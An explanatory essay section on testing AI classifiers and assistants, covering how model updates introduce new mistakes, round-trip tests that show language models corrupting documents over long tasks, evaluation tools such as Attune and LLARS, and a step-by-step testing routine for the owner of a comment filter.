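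Ordinary retraining does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using records about reoffending, loans and hospital deaths. The larger training sets improved every classifier, but the compatibility scores were low, ranging from 0.40 to 0.76. Scores this low are possible only when the new version still makes many mistakes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new version is wrong in 15% of cases, so the score can't fall below 65/80, or 0.81.

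Developers can reduce the problem by increasing the penalty for new mistakes during training:

*L*′ = *L* + λ*D*.

*L* is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and *D* is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right. When λ, the weight on *D*, is 1, a new mistake is penalized twice as heavily as an old one. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a significant loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, since a new mistake matters most to the people whose cases it affects.

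The owner of a filter that runs on a language model can't change how the model learns, and the provider may replace the model at any time. But the owner can keep a set of labelled comments, run it through each new version and read the comments that the new version gets wrong and the previous one got right. The same check is needed after rewriting a prompt. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which one participant wanted to change how a language model scored a few records, but the model rescored everything.

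### Short tests and long tasks

A filter makes each decision separately, so a sample of decisions is a fair test. But an assistant that works on the same document for weeks can build on its own mistakes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with a test that needs no answer key. They told a model to change a document and then undo the change. For example, the model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is a mistake.

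They ran ten of these round trips in a row on real documents from 52 fields, such as recipes, subtitles and computer code. By the end, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Newer models may do better, since the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved had risen from 15% to 72% in 16 months.

Results after one round trip were a poor predictor of results after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after the first, but by the tenth GPT 5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi to 64%. Most of the damage came from occasional severe failures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, 6.5% of runs lost at least 10 points in the first round trip, and 38% had at least one such loss by the end of the tenth. A user who checked only one edit would usually find nothing wrong.

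To test an assistant for long tasks, a teacher has to treat a whole task as one trial, so twenty correct edits in one document count as one success. Someone who keeps accounts or recipe collections could ask the assistant to make a change to a copy and then reverse it, repeat this a few times, and compare the result with the original. They should also check the copy before each reversal, because an assistant that changed nothing would pass the test.

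### Software that helps people test

Some recent tools make it easier to keep track of test cases. Attune, which Chopra and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a language model to score records such as job applications or descriptions of patients. Users who disagree with a score can enter their own, which adds the record to a personal test set. After each change, Attune shows how often its scores match the user's and how far apart they are on average. The researchers added this feature after interviewing 12 people who worked with language models, because those with subjective tasks had struggled to tell whether they were making progress.

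Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune. They quickly trusted the scoring criteria it had drafted because they could read and understand its rules. That is a weaker basis for trust than a test, because people can agree with a system's rules and still disagree with its decisions, as CLIPR's users did.

A test set built from cases where the teacher disagreed with the system gives a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose a filter classifies 90% of comments correctly and its owner records ten of its mistakes. The filter scores 0% on those ten. If a new prompt corrects eight of them, the score rises to 80%, even if the prompt has caused 50 new mistakes elsewhere. The recorded mistakes are useful for checking that old problems don't return, but the owner needs a random sample of comments to estimate how often the filter is wrong.

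*LLARS* (2026) describes a shared workspace where specialists and developers write prompts, run them on several models and rate the results. In one project on online counselling, five professionals and a language model each rated 253 email subject lines from 11 models. In interviews, six specialists and three developers said the workspace saved time and made collaboration easier. Specialists also said that trying out prompts gave them a feel for how to word them. The interviews did not establish whether the specialists had become better at finding a model's mistakes.

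Yang and colleagues proposed having people choose test cases before they start teaching. The software would warn them if the cases were one-sided, for example if they included only unwanted comments and none to keep. Later, it would show the model's answer to each case. This would suit people who think in terms of what goes in and what should come out. They would also have to decide what they want before the model's answers could influence them. The researchers did not test this design.

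### A routine for the owner of a filter

These findings suggest a routine that requires no programming, though it remains to be seen whether busy people would keep it up.

1. Read about 20 recent comments and decide what should happen to each, before writing any instructions. Write down the reasons for the difficult ones.
2. Set aside 100 more comments, chosen at random from several weeks and several videos. Leave them unread until the filter is ready to test.
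3. List a few comments that the filter must get right, such as a threat that mentions no place, a friend's rude joke and an insult that someone quotes in order to object to it.
4. Teach the filter with other comments. When it seems good enough, label the 100 without looking at its decisions, then compare. Count wrong removals and missed comments separately.
5. Open at least 20 of the filter's removals from the real feed, chosen at random. The 100 comments may include only a handful of removals.
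6. If the results lead to a change in the filter, treat those comments as teaching examples from then on, and use a fresh sample for the next test.
7. After every change, including a new model from the provider, run all the old comments again and read those that have changed from right to wrong.
8. Check another 20 random removals every month, because the people who comment and the things they say will change.

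Labelling 100 comments at five seconds each takes a little over eight minutes. For many owners, the harder limit is how few comments the filter removes. Someone who could accept one wrong removal in 20 needs to see 59 correct removals in a row, and someone who could accept only one in 100 needs to see 299. If the filter removes three comments a day, reaching 299 will take more than three months, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.
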